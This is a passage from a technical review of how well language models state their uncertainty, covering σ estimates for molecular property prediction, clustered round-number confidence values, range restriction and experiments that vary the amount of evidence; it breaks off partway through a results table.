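The rank correlation between σ and the size of the error was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 on the clean data sets, with a maximum of 0.46. Each value is uncertain by about ±0.15 because it comes from only 150 molecules.

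Even a model that always stated the correct σ would score below 1 here, because a prediction with a large σ is sometimes nearly right by luck. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) simulated errors from normal distributions with known σ. The rank correlation between these σs and the errors was 0.55 over a wide range of σ. It was 0.31 when the largest σ was three times the smallest, a range they consider more realistic for chemical data.

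So a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 could come from σs that are almost perfect, or from widely spread σs that are often wrong. To find out which, Rasmussen and colleagues suggest drawing artificial errors from the stated σs many times, computing the rank correlation each time, and comparing the average with the observed value. For nine conventional models of a property related to lipophilicity, the observed correlations were 0.10 to 0.14, while correct σs of the same spread would have given 0.18 to 0.21. The same calculation for the seven language models would be a better test of their σs than the raw correlations are.

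Luck also explains why the models' errors correlated much more weakly with similarity than σ did. With 30 examples, the median rank correlation with similarity was −0.21 for the errors and −0.56 for σ. With the largest context, it was −0.12 and −0.49. If σ has a correlation of −0.56 with similarity and about 0.3 with the errors, and similarity is related to the errors only through σ, the errors should have a correlation of roughly −0.56 × 0.3, or −0.17, with similarity. The same estimate for the largest context is −0.15. Both estimates are close to the observed values, so the weaker correlations are not evidence that the models relied on similarity too much.

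Conventional methods rank errors no more reliably than the language models do. Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, compared many of these methods on five data sets, and none ranked errors well on all five. On lipophilicity, their correlations with error ranged from −0.17 to 0.34. Busch and colleagues compared the seven language models with TabPFN at 30 examples and found a clear difference in how well they ranked errors in only 6 of 21 cases. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did better than TabPFN on lipophilicity, and TabPFN did better than four of the language models on antiviral.

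The conventional methods also gave default values and overconfident ones. In 4 of its 12 fits with 30 examples, the Gaussian process found no usable pattern and gave every molecule the same σ, the standard deviation of the training values. This default is sensible because it matches the spread of the data. Groups of neural networks used the disagreement among their members as σ, and their errors were about 4 to 32 times as large as this σ, a far bigger gap than GPT-4o's on correlations.

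More examples improved the predictions, but the quality of the ranking by σ showed no clear trend from 30 examples to the largest context. The extra examples therefore didn't make σ better at separating good predictions from bad ones. They may still have changed σ, since halving it for every molecule would leave the ranking unchanged.

Each model was called three times per molecule, so the standard deviation of its three predictions can also serve as an uncertainty estimate. It ranked the errors better than the stated σ in only 8 of 126 combinations of model, clean data set and context size. Adding it to the stated σ changed the ranking by a median of zero. With only three calls, asking the model for σ was the better method.

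### Thirty values for 150 molecules

The models stated few distinct σs. After the three replies for each molecule were averaged, the median number of distinct values among the 150 molecules in each combination was 30. Averaging had raised that number, because it creates values that the model never wrote. For example, replies of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 average to 0.533, and a model that used only seven evenly spaced values could produce 19 different averages. The 450 individual replies in each combination contained between 7 and 37 distinct σs.

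Counting distinct values can make a scale look finer than it is, because a value that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a hundred times. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in models that score other models' answers from 0 to 100. The models used 33 to 37 different scores, but ties were as frequent as they would be with only 7 to 10 equally common scores. The researchers calculated the figure of 7 to 10 by taking the inverse of the probability that two random answers get the same score.

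A model could therefore state 30 distinct σs and still have a default. If it gave 121 of the 150 molecules a σ of 0.6 and each of the other 29 a unique value, Gondara and colleagues' measure would count those 30 values as only 1.5 levels. By the same measure, GPT-4o's σs for correlations counted as at most 1.8 levels, since it gave 0.1 in 74% of cases.

Using only a few distinct uncertainty values does little by itself to lower a rank correlation. If a model sorted the molecules perfectly but used only seven values, each equally often, its rank correlation with the true order would still be 0.99. The low correlations between stated uncertainty and error must have other causes.

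Ties matter more in *selective prediction*, where a user keeps the predictions with the smallest σ and discards or measures the rest. Suppose the user wants the most certain 75 of 150 molecules, and 60 have a σ below 0.6 while 30 have a σ of exactly 0.6. The user must then fill the last 15 places from 30 molecules with the same σ, and the selection can depend on their order in the file.

In *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), keeping the 30 most certain of 50 answers to school mathematics problems gave an accuracy of 100%, but the cutoff fell inside a group of eight tied answers. Ordering the tied answers differently could have lowered accuracy to 96.7%, and the average over all orders was 99.17%. These figures are consistent with one of the eight being wrong and only two of the eight being kept, so that the wrong answer would be included a quarter of the time. In *Elicitation format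 changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026), a model's stated confidence about tissue images took only four values. That study broke ties at random 200 times because the order of the file might be related to the right answers.

Busch and colleagues calculate the average over all tie orders directly. If k molecules are to be kept, B is the group below the cut, T is the tied group of m molecules, and r places remain, the expected mean squared error is

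(1/k) × (Σ e² over B + (r/m) × Σ e² over T).

In the example with 15 places for 30 tied molecules, each molecule counts as half. The cut split a tied group in 286 of 336 combinations, including those with the other selections of examples. However, the order of tied molecules usually made little difference. The median gap between the best and worst orders was 0.03 in the selected half's error.

That small gap is evidence against a dominant value. If a model had written one σ in 74% of its replies, as GPT-4o did, then at least 41% of molecules (0.74³) would have received that value in all three calls, assuming independent replies. If the cutoff for the selected half fell inside a group that large, the order of the tied molecules could change that half's error by 0.2 or more at the error levels typical of the clean data sets. This test could miss a default at the very top or bottom of the range,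 so counting how often each σ occurs would be better.

Selecting predictions by their uncertainty did improve accuracy. On the antiviral data, keeping the half with the lowest uncertainty reduced the typical language model's error by 16% to 32%, compared with 33% to 51% for TabPFN once it had 60 examples. On the lipophilicity data with few examples, selection helped the language models at least as much as it helped the conventional methods.

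### Uncertainty about memorised values

If a model recalls a published value, its σ should be close to zero. On ESOL, Busch and colleagues compared two groups of molecules: 63 whose value at least one of the seven models had reproduced to three figures, and 50 whose value none had reproduced. The other 37 values had too few digits for the test. The table shows selected results with 976 examples. The last two columns give the error divided by the stated σ. This ratio should be about 1 if σ has the right size.

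| Model | Error, recalled | Error, never recalled | Error/σ, recalled | Error/σ, never recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1.22 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| TabPFN | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 1.36 |

Every language model stated smaller σs for the recalled molecules at every context size, but the reduction was smaller than the reduction in error. Sonnet 5.5's errors on recalled molecules were less than half the size its σ implied, so it was underconfident there. On never-recalled molecules it was somewhat overconfident. (Dividing its error by its error in units of σ doesn't give a typical σ, because each column is a separate average over molecules.)

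Some of the reduction in σ is probably unrelated to recall. TabPFN has no access to published values, yet its error was also about 1.3 times as large on the never-recalled molecules, so the recalled ones were easier to predict even without recall. The groups were also the same for every model, although Sonnet 5.5 had reproduced about 42 of the 63 recalled values, Gemini 3.8 Flash about 14 and GLM 5.3 Flash 3. Grouping the molecules by what each model had reproduced would test the effect of recall more directly.

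σ ranked errors better on ESOL than on the clean data sets, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6. The researchers take this as a sign that the models can distinguish values they recall from others, but TabPFN's correlations on ESOL were just as high, so the data set itself may account for the improvement.

Variation across repeated calls was a clearer sign of recall than the stated σ. With 976 examples, Sonnet 5.5 gave three identical predictions for 38% of the recalled molecules and 18% of the others. On memorised data, the spread of its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the error, compared with 0.40 for its stated σ.

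The overall size of σ on ESOL was reasonable. Across all 150 molecules, the seven models' errors were 0.72 to 1.02 times the stated σ. The study doesn't assess the size of σ on the clean data sets, where doing so would be more informative.

### Differences from the GPT-4o experiment

The contrast with GPT-4o's 0.1 is large, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Correlations | Molecules |
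|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o | Seven models from 2026 |
| Data in the prompt | Names and descriptions only | 30 to 1,000 measured examples |
| Meaning of σ | "A measure of uncertainty" | Covers the measured value about 68% of the time |
| Quantity | A correlation between −1 and 1 | A physical or biological measurement |
| Calls per σ | One | Average of three |

Any of the first four differences could explain why σ varied. Newer models may be better at estimating the error in their own predictions. Examples show how much the measured values scatter, which gives even a model that estimates its error poorly a sensible scale for σ. The definition may have steered the models away from sampling variation. Chemists often report errors for these properties, so the training text probably contains more guidance on the size of those errors. Averaging could have added distinct values, but it can't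 by itself explain why σ varied with similarity.

The study can't show which of these differences matters, because it never changes one while holding the others fixed. Giving GPT-6 Astra the original correlation prompt would isolate the effect of a newer model. Asking the seven models for σ on the same molecules with no examples would show how much of the variation depends on data in the prompt.

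## Experiments that vary the amount of evidence

Busch and colleagues didn't track how σ changed as the number of examples in a prompt increased. To interpret those changes, we would need to know how much σ should fall, which depends on what the uncertainty is about.

### How fast uncertainty should shrink

The standard error of a mean is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of single observations, so four times as much data halves the standard error. The uncertainty about one new observation combines the variation between individuals with the uncertainty about the mean. It equals s√(1 + 1/n), which barely changes as n grows. The table applies both formulas to the blood sugar survey, where s was 30.

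| People measured | σ for the average | σ for one new person |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 36 | 5 | 30.4 |
| 144 | 2.5 | 30.1 |

A model that always answered 30 would be nearly right about the new person but badly wrong about the average. In the molecule study, σ had to cover a single measured value, so it should have fallen by about as much as the prediction errors did, 8% to 37%. Under the 1/√n rule, going from 30 to 1,000 examples would have cut σ nearly sixfold.

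The rule applies to independent observations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes how to estimate how much content on a platform violates its policies. Doubling the number of labelled items narrows the interval by a factor of about √2, but the effective sample size can be well below the number of items if a few of them have most of the weight. Likewise, ten news stories copied from one agency provide little more evidence than one story.

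Additional evidence can raise or lower the probability that an answer is right, by an amount that varies from question to question. For example, a detective should become less confident when a clue rules out the main suspect. A test of stated confidence therefore has to average over many questions or work out the correct change for each one.

### Functions known at a few points

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, showed language models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other positions. The points had no measurement noise, and enough of them would determine the curve exactly (two for a straight line, three for a parabola), so 1/√n is the wrong benchmark here. The main experiments measured uncertainty from token probabilities and from the variance of 50 repeated answers, rather than asking the models to state it.

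For comparison, the researchers generated many curves from the right family, kept those that passed through the given points, and measured how much these curves disagreed at each position. Given two points on a bell curve, for example, the curves often disagree most around the unseen peak. A model whose uncertainty reflects the evidence should be least certain there.

With a neutral prompt, the rank correlation between the models' uncertainty and this disagreement was often weak or negative. The researchers then added a warning that "many functions of the stated family can still fit the observations". When they asked about each position in a separate prompt, this warning made the answers spread out more where the curve was ambiguous and improved the correlation. An unrelated warning about the colour, texture and smell of food left the answers close to those from the neutral prompt.

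The relevant warning added no evidence about the curve, since more than one curve could already fit the two points. The models could therefore produce a more suitable spread, but usually did so only when the prompt mentioned the ambiguity. The size of the effect varied among the six models.

The warning had much less effect when a single prompt asked for all the positions at once. Each number then depended on the ones the model had already written, so the curves were smoother but fit the given points less closely. The two measures of uncertainty could also give different results, because a model could assign high probabilities to the tokens of each curve and still write a different curve the next time.

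Lei and Cooper showed models 20 points on a curve, one at a time, in 300 runs with six families of curves. The models' average token confidence fell at first and then recovered, whereas a Gaussian process given the same points became steadily more certain. Confidence reached its minimum sooner when the most informative points came first, and stayed high for longer when the least informative came first.

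A temporary drop in confidence as points arrive isn't necessarily a mistake, even though, as Lei and Cooper note, the set of curves that fit can only shrink. Someone who sees two points may be fairly sure of a straight line, and a third point off that line should make them less sure. The Gaussian process couldn't have shown such a drop, because with fixed settings its σ depends on the points' horizontal positions, not their heights. The effect of order is harder to defend, because the same 20 points support the same conclusion in any order, yet the language models could end up with different results when the order changed.

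In a side experiment, the researchers did ask the model to name the shape of the curve and state its confidence. In some of the published examples, the model's numerical predictions formed a rising line, yet it called the shape "unclear" and gave a low confidence. A model's stated uncertainty can thus differ from the uncertainty in its predictions.

### One phrase for the spread of 100 numbers

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models 100 simulated estimates of a risk, such as a catastrophic flood next year. The models had to choose one phrase for how likely the event was and one of seven phrases, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", for how uncertain the estimate was.

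The numbers came from Beta distributions with ten different modes (the most likely value) and ten values of k, from 50 to 950. The researchers call k the prior sample size; it equals the pseudo-count a + b. Every prompt contained 100 numbers, and a higher k made them cluster more tightly. With a mode of 0.45, the standard deviation is 0.070 at k = 50 and 0.016 at k = 950.

The phrases hardly varied with k. Models mostly chose moderate ones such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", and no model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, but it scored 0.96 for likelihood, where it matched one phrase to each mode without being told the mode, so it could clearly extract some information from the list of numbers. Stating the mode and k in the prompt didn't improve its uncertainty score.

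These scores are less bad than they look, because each is the share of comparisons in the right order multiplied by a penalty for unused phrases. A model that used only two of the seven phrases, in perfect order, would score 0.36.

k is an imperfect measure of spread because, at the same k, estimates near 0 or 1 cluster more tightly. The standard deviation is 0.035 with a mode of 0.05 and k = 50, but 0.040 with a mode of 0.45 and k = 150. A model that judged certainty by the visible spread would correctly rate the first set of numbers as more certain, but the score would count that as an error.

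When the researchers scored the phrases against the variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. No model used all seven phrases, so the penalty must have lowered this score, and GPT-5.4 must have ordered at least 62% of the comparisons correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Its phrases therefore followed the spread of the numbers to some extent, though they gave little information about k.

The models' caution about extreme phrases was also partly reasonable. Even the widest distribution had a standard deviation of only 0.07, so "completely uncertain" would have described any of the distributions poorly. But that doesn't explain why the models rarely chose the more confident phrases for the narrowest distributions.

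GPT-4 had shown a cruder version of this problem two years earlier. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave it 20 numbers, such as heights, and asked for the phrase that best described the chance of the next one falling in a given interval. In one example, 12 of the 20 heights were below 99 and only 2 were below 80, so the phrase should have been "maybe" for the first interval and "almost certainly not" for the second. GPT-4 tended to keep the same phrase as the interval's limits moved through five confidence levels. It got a nearly perfect score on a measure that only required the phrases never to change in the wrong direction, but a much lower one on a stricter measure that required a change when the observed proportions warranted one. The number of observations was always 20, so this experiment didn't test the effect of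 sample size either.

### Removing the context

*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* varies the evidence by shortening or removing the passage that contains the answer to a question. The experiment used 400 passages and kept all of the text, the first 50%, 30% or 10%, or none. GPT-4o-mini answered each question ten times in one to three words. The entropy of the answers rose as the text got shorter, and was about 80% lower with the full text than with none.

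The share of answers that agree with the most common one was less responsive than entropy, although both came from the same ten answers. If five of the ten are identical, the share is 0.5 whether the other five agree on a different answer or all differ, while the entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 1.50 in the second. On 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy fell to 0.05 without it, but the share was still 0.52. Across all 400 questions, the advantage of entropy was modest. With half the text, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy and the share explained 19%.

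Cutting a passage in half doesn't always remove half the evidence, since the sentence with the answer may be in either half. More seriously, when the passage was missing, the model gave the same wrong answer nearly every time to 41 of the 400 questions. Asked what AFC stands for, it gave the Asian football body instead of the American Football Conference. Its answers had no entropy, so sampling wrongly suggested that it was certain.

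*Prompting the Unknown* (Zhang, Verma and colleagues, 2024) proves that the entropy of responses falls as a prompt includes more relevant information, assuming an idealised model of how language models interpret prompts. In the 41 cases above, entropy was already zero before the model had the relevant information, so it could not fall further.

When a passage is missing, a model's stated uncertainty could be more accurate than the variation among its sampled answers, because the model can detect the gap and give a low confidence. It could also be less accurate if the model gives ten different answers and states 90% confidence in each. Evidence that sampled answers change when context is missing therefore doesn't show that stated uncertainty changes too.

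In one test in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), reducing a video from 18 frames to 6 changed the model's stated confidence by less than 6%. The paper compares this with a proportional drop of 67% and concludes that confidence doesn't track the evidence. That standard is too demanding, because frames from the same video often show nearly the same scene, so removing two-thirds of them may remove far less than two-thirds of the evidence. Comparing the change in confidence with the change in accuracy would be fairer.

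### Stated confidence as clues arrive

In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four older open models guess an object or a city from a series of clues, and asked for their confidence from 0 to 100 after each clue. They also used quiz questions with clues that became more specific. They measured the trend in confidence with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of turns in a conversation and is 1 if confidence always rises and 0 if it never changes or has no overall direction. The table shows the results for two Llama 3.1 models.

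| Model and prompt | Objects | Cities | Quiz set GRACE | Quiz set TrickMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, confidence only | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 8B, reasoning first | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 70B, confidence only | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 70B, reasoning first | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The smaller model guessed the city correctly only 14.5% of the time, and its directly stated confidence was off by 75 points on average. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 89%. That confidence did not tend to rise as the clues accumulated, but the same model's confidence rose clearly on the quiz questions, and on the cities when it reasoned first. Its response to evidence depended on the task and the prompt, so a single test can't establish that a model always states a default.

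Confidence might also rise just because a conversation is getting longer. To check, Zhang and colleagues replaced a clue with an uninformative exchange, such as "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes." The method that best separated real clues from this filler was to ask the model whether the clues were enough to settle the answer and use token probabilities to measure its confidence.

In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) varied the evidence in 45 invented patient descriptions. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, chose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems caused by depression, and stated the probability that its choice was right. Each figure below is the average of nine answers.

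| Evidence in the description | Clear | Key information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for Alzheimer-type | 85.0% | 77.8% |
| Moderate for Alzheimer-type | 85.0% | 68.9% |
| Balanced | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| Moderate for depression | 80.6% | 71.1% |
| Strong for depression | 85.0% | 75.0% |

The model's confidence responded to the evidence, but over too narrow a range. Missing information lowered the average confidence in every row, by about 10 points overall. But the average was 85.0% in three conditions, and the model was no more confident with strong evidence for Alzheimer-type decline than with moderate evidence. It seems to have had a usual maximum of 85%, even though all its answers in those three conditions were correct. With balanced evidence, it stated 70%, when the probability should be near 50%.

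### The direction and size of an update

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested the probabilities stated by newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models judged how likely a conclusion was, then judged it again in separate calls that added one sentence strengthening or weakening it. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby weakens that conclusion.

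In all 15 combinations of model and settings, the average probability moved in the direction that human annotators had marked, by 16 to 29 points. Each figure is the mean of the strengthening and weakening effects, so the average probability was 32 to 58 points higher after a strengthening sentence than after a weakening one. These models therefore did not state a constant probability on this task.

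The wording of the evidence also mattered. When the new sentence began with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned", the move was 2 to 9 points smaller in 13 of the 15 combinations. Giving hearsay less weight is sensible, but that alone wouldn't explain why the hearsay wording also caused more moves in the wrong direction in several combinations.

A probability that starts at 100% can't rise, however strong the new evidence is. Jhang found that asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of answers at the extremes by 7 to 39 percentage points.

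The annotations give only the direction of the change, so they can't show whether 16 or 29 points was the right amount. Bayes' rule can give the size of the change. Suppose a model puts the probability of diabetes at 30% and rates a new glucose reading as three times as likely in people with diabetes as in others. The odds go from 3:7 to 9:7, so the probability should rise to 56%.

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with real patient records and seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' updated probabilities typically differed from the calculated ones by 24 to 50 points. For every model except GPT-4o, the updated probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the one from before the extra measurements.

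However, these are the token probabilities of "T" (diabetic) and "F" (not diabetic), which the researchers used because the models often refused to state a confidence when asked. The prompt asked for a classification, so a model that assigns diabetes a 60% probability can reasonably answer "T" every time, with a token probability near 100%. This may explain some of the gap, so the experiment is weak evidence about how stated confidence would change.

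In another experiment, Pal and colleagues did collect stated probabilities, for open questions on a forecasting site. They then had the models bet on the same questions at given odds. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time, whether the researchers used stated or token probabilities. A stated probability can therefore change with the evidence and still predict the model's actions poorly.

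### What a count of repeated values would miss

In the medical experiment, counting repeated values would have identified 85% as a likely default. Varying the evidence showed that the model did give lower values when information was missing, but not by enough. Counting can also miss a problem, because values may vary with the wording of the prompt or the length of the conversation instead of the evidence.

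None of these experiments measured how much a stated σ changed with the evidence when the correct σ was known. A simple test would give a model 25, 100 or 400 numbers with a standard deviation of 40 and ask for a σ for the underlying mean and a σ for the next number. The first should fall from 8 to 4 to 2 as the sample grows, while the second should stay at about 40. A model with a default would leave both unchanged, and one that had only learned to associate more data with a smaller σ would reduce both.

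The same design could test whether a model distinguishes independent evidence from copies. The prompt would list each of the 100 numbers four times, with a note that the extra entries are copies. Because copies add no information, the σ for the mean should stay at 4. A model that answered 2 would be treating all 400 entries as independent.

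## Percentage confidence in answers

People who ask a language model how sure it is usually want a percentage, such as 90% confidence that its answer is right, rather than a spread. As with standard deviations, a model that keeps giving the same percentage isn't necessarily using a default, so one has to compare the percentage with how often the answers were right.

### Round numbers near the top of the scale

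In 2023, Xiong and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in their answers to school mathematics problems. Most of the values were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Across eight data sets, the average AUROC ranged from 0.51 for GPT-3 to 0.63 for GPT-4, so stated confidence only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

When the researchers told GPT-4 to reason step by step, it solved 93.6% of the problems and gave 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was low, at 0.064, much as in the earlier example of a model that always says 80%. The prompt had raised its accuracy closer to its stated confidence, which stayed the same.

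Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, found that models repeatedly used a few high-confidence expressions, such as 0.8, 0.9 and "Highly Likely". They point out that this habit makes a model look well calibrated whenever its accuracy is between 70% and 90%. To measure the habit, they sorted the stated values into ten bins and computed an evenness score, which is 1 if all the bins are equally full and 0 if one bin holds everything. Llama 2 70B, expressing its confidence in words on a broad multiple-choice exam, scored 0.096, which implies that at least 94% of its answers were in the same bin. A higher score isn't always better, since a model that was always right should put every answer in the top bin.

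Newer models' confidence figures also cluster. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six of these models questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them state their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100.

| Model | Most common value | Share of answers | Share of top three values | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 |
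| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 |

Answers at the models' most common ratings were less accurate than those ratings implied. Gemini was right on only 79% of the answers it rated 100, and GPT-5.2 on 85% of those it rated 95. Gemini's accuracy over all its answers was 78%, so a rating of 100 gave almost no information about whether an answer was right. Dai and Wang conclude that the dominant value works as a default.

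Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, but if 68.4% of its answers were given 100% confidence and 79% of those were right, the AUROC could be at most about 0.57. The published figures are averages over three data sets, which may explain part of the gap, but the study's AUROC values need checking against the individual replies. The counts of repeated confidence values don't depend on the AUROC values.

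### Do models imitate how people talk?

Xiong and colleagues suggest that models copy the way people state confidence. People often write that they are 90% or 95% sure but rarely 83% sure, so a model trained on their text would learn which numbers are common in such statements. The evidence is indirect, as earlier research had found similar patterns in the kind of text that GPT-like models learn from. A direct test would train two copies of a model on texts whose writers favor different percentages, then compare the percentages the models state.

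Dai and Wang's experiment with unusual scales adds some support. They asked models for confidence on ranges such as 0 to 73 or 14 to 86, and the models still preferred round numbers. The number 70 has no special meaning on a scale that ends at 73, so the preference must have come from somewhere other than the question. However, the models might prefer round numbers in all numerical ratings, for reasons unrelated to how people talk about confidence.

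Imitation also doesn't explain why models differ. They learn from broadly similar text, but the values they state most often range from 90 to 100, and some recent models rarely go above 90. Later training probably contributes to these differences. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences causes overconfidence because it rewards the answers people like. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites work by Xie and colleagues in which models trained to reproduce example answers tended to be calibrated, while reinforcement learning made them overconfident. Models might therefore state round numbers because they imitate text, and choose high ones because of reward training.

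### Six models and three answers about happiness

Brianne Lee, an independent researcher, argues in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) that stated confidence is mostly a trait of the model. Her study uses three short handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Three community college students, a man of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45, wrote them for extra credit and recorded their age and gender.

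The texts go against stereotype. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, calling happiness a concept with many interpretations, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. Each model saw all three texts and matched them to the three labels, giving a confidence from 0 to 100 and a short reason for each match. Random matching would get a third right on average.

The accuracy figures below cover only sessions that gave no information about where the texts came from. The other columns also include sessions that mentioned a biology exam or a survey, or that reminded the model that writers adapt to their readers.

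| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Standard deviation | Correlation with being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67.7 | 7.0 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88.0 | 5.2 | 0.02 |

The most accurate model was among the least confident, and DeepSeek V4 was highly confident but did worse than random matching. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o stated slightly higher confidence when they were wrong. Based on the published figures, GPT-4o's average confidence was about 5 points higher for wrong matches than for right ones, while Claude's was only about 2.5 points higher for right ones.

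Lee concludes that a stated confidence is a far better predictor of which model produced it than of whether the answer is right. By a rough calculation from the table, differences between the models' averages account for about 60% of the variation in confidence across all 2,019 matches. Within a single model, being right or wrong accounts for at most 7% of the variation. That maximum is for GPT-4o, which was more confident on average when it was wrong.

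Overconfidence can change from one model generation to the next. GPT-4o's average confidence was 60 points above its accuracy, while GPT-5.6 Sol's nearly matched its accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous text. DeepSeek V4, also a recent model, never declined, so newer models don't necessarily show the same improvement.

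### Range restriction

Two quantities can correlate only if both vary. If a model's stated confidence is always 88%, its correlation with any other quantity is undefined, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the confidence, which is zero. If the stated confidence is nearly always 88%, the correlation is defined but can't be high.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets half of them wrong, stating 90% confidence in 95 answers and 60% in the other five. Even in the best case, where all five low ratings go to wrong answers, the other 45 wrong answers have the same rating as the 50 right ones, so the correlation between confidence and correctness is only 0.23. Statisticians call this weakening of the correlation *range restriction*.

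Lee attributes DeepSeek V4's correlation of almost zero to range restriction, since its standard deviation of 5.2 points was the smallest of the six. She rightly warns against taking the low correlation as a sign of good calibration. However, the limit on the correlation comes from how often one value recurs, not from a small standard deviation. A model that gave 95% to every right answer and 85% to every wrong one, with half its answers right, would have a correlation of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, compared with 6.5 for the model in the example above. A count of DeepSeek's individual values would show how much range restriction matters in its case.

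### Can one hard task establish a trait?

Every session used the same three texts, and only their order and the framing changed. A model should therefore state about the same confidence each time, and whether it matches a text correctly in a given session depends largely on chance. This makes a narrow spread of confidence, or a weak correlation between confidence and correctness, poor evidence of a default on this task. The level of DeepSeek's confidence, 88%, is harder to defend because nothing in the texts justified it.

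The choice of texts also makes negative correlations more likely. A reader who associates formal writing with age will be most confident about the texts that best fit that association, but in this set the association points to the wrong person. People might make the same mistake, but the study has no human comparison. Its significance tests for the correlations treat the three matches in a session as independent, although one wrong match forces at least one other match to be wrong. Lee acknowledges both limits and presents the work as a case study.

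A model's average confidence may vary between tasks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a question-answering test for AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. One group of 123 such answers had a mean confidence of 98.5 and an accuracy of 83%. The same model averaged 62.4 on the happiness texts, the lowest of Lee's six models. Its confidence clearly varied with the kind of task, but much less with whether its answers within a task were correct.

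### Confidence that follows the difficulty of the question

Other experiments show the same division within a single test. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each question 30 times in separate conversations and requested its confidence after every answer. The questions included easy ones, such as which digit is the only even prime number, and harder ones, such as the 50th decimal digit of pi. Its confidence averaged 0.99 on the easy questions. Confidence varied mainly with the difficulty or content of the question, and for any one question it was nearly the same whichever answer GPT-4o had given.

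A confidence percentage can be useful even if it depends only on the question. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated an estimator that was given the difficulty of each question and ignored the answer. They assigned 100,000 questions a difficulty between 0 and 1 and drew ten answers to each, with the chance of a right answer set by the difficulty. The estimator had almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83. A good AUROC doesn't show that a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers to the same question. It may only show that confidence is lower on harder questions, which helps a user decide what to check but not which of two answers to the same question to believe.

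Xia and colleagues also tested eleven real models on factual questions. They measured how much more confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. For stated confidence, the difference was 3 points on a set of science questions and 7 points on a set that includes obscure facts. For the probability that the same models assigned to "true" when asked whether an answer was correct, the differences were 18 and 25 points. A small difference can be appropriate, because two different answers can both be unlikely, but on the second set the stated confidence was also far too high, with a calibration error of 0.61.

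In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) had two models answer exam questions without seeing the multiple-choice options, then reread their own reasoning and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The ratings were a more useful signal on some exams.

| Exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy | Gemini 3.1 Pro, AUROC | Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy | Claude Sonnet 4.6, AUROC |
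|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing) | 80.5% | 0.751 | 74.4% | 0.787 |
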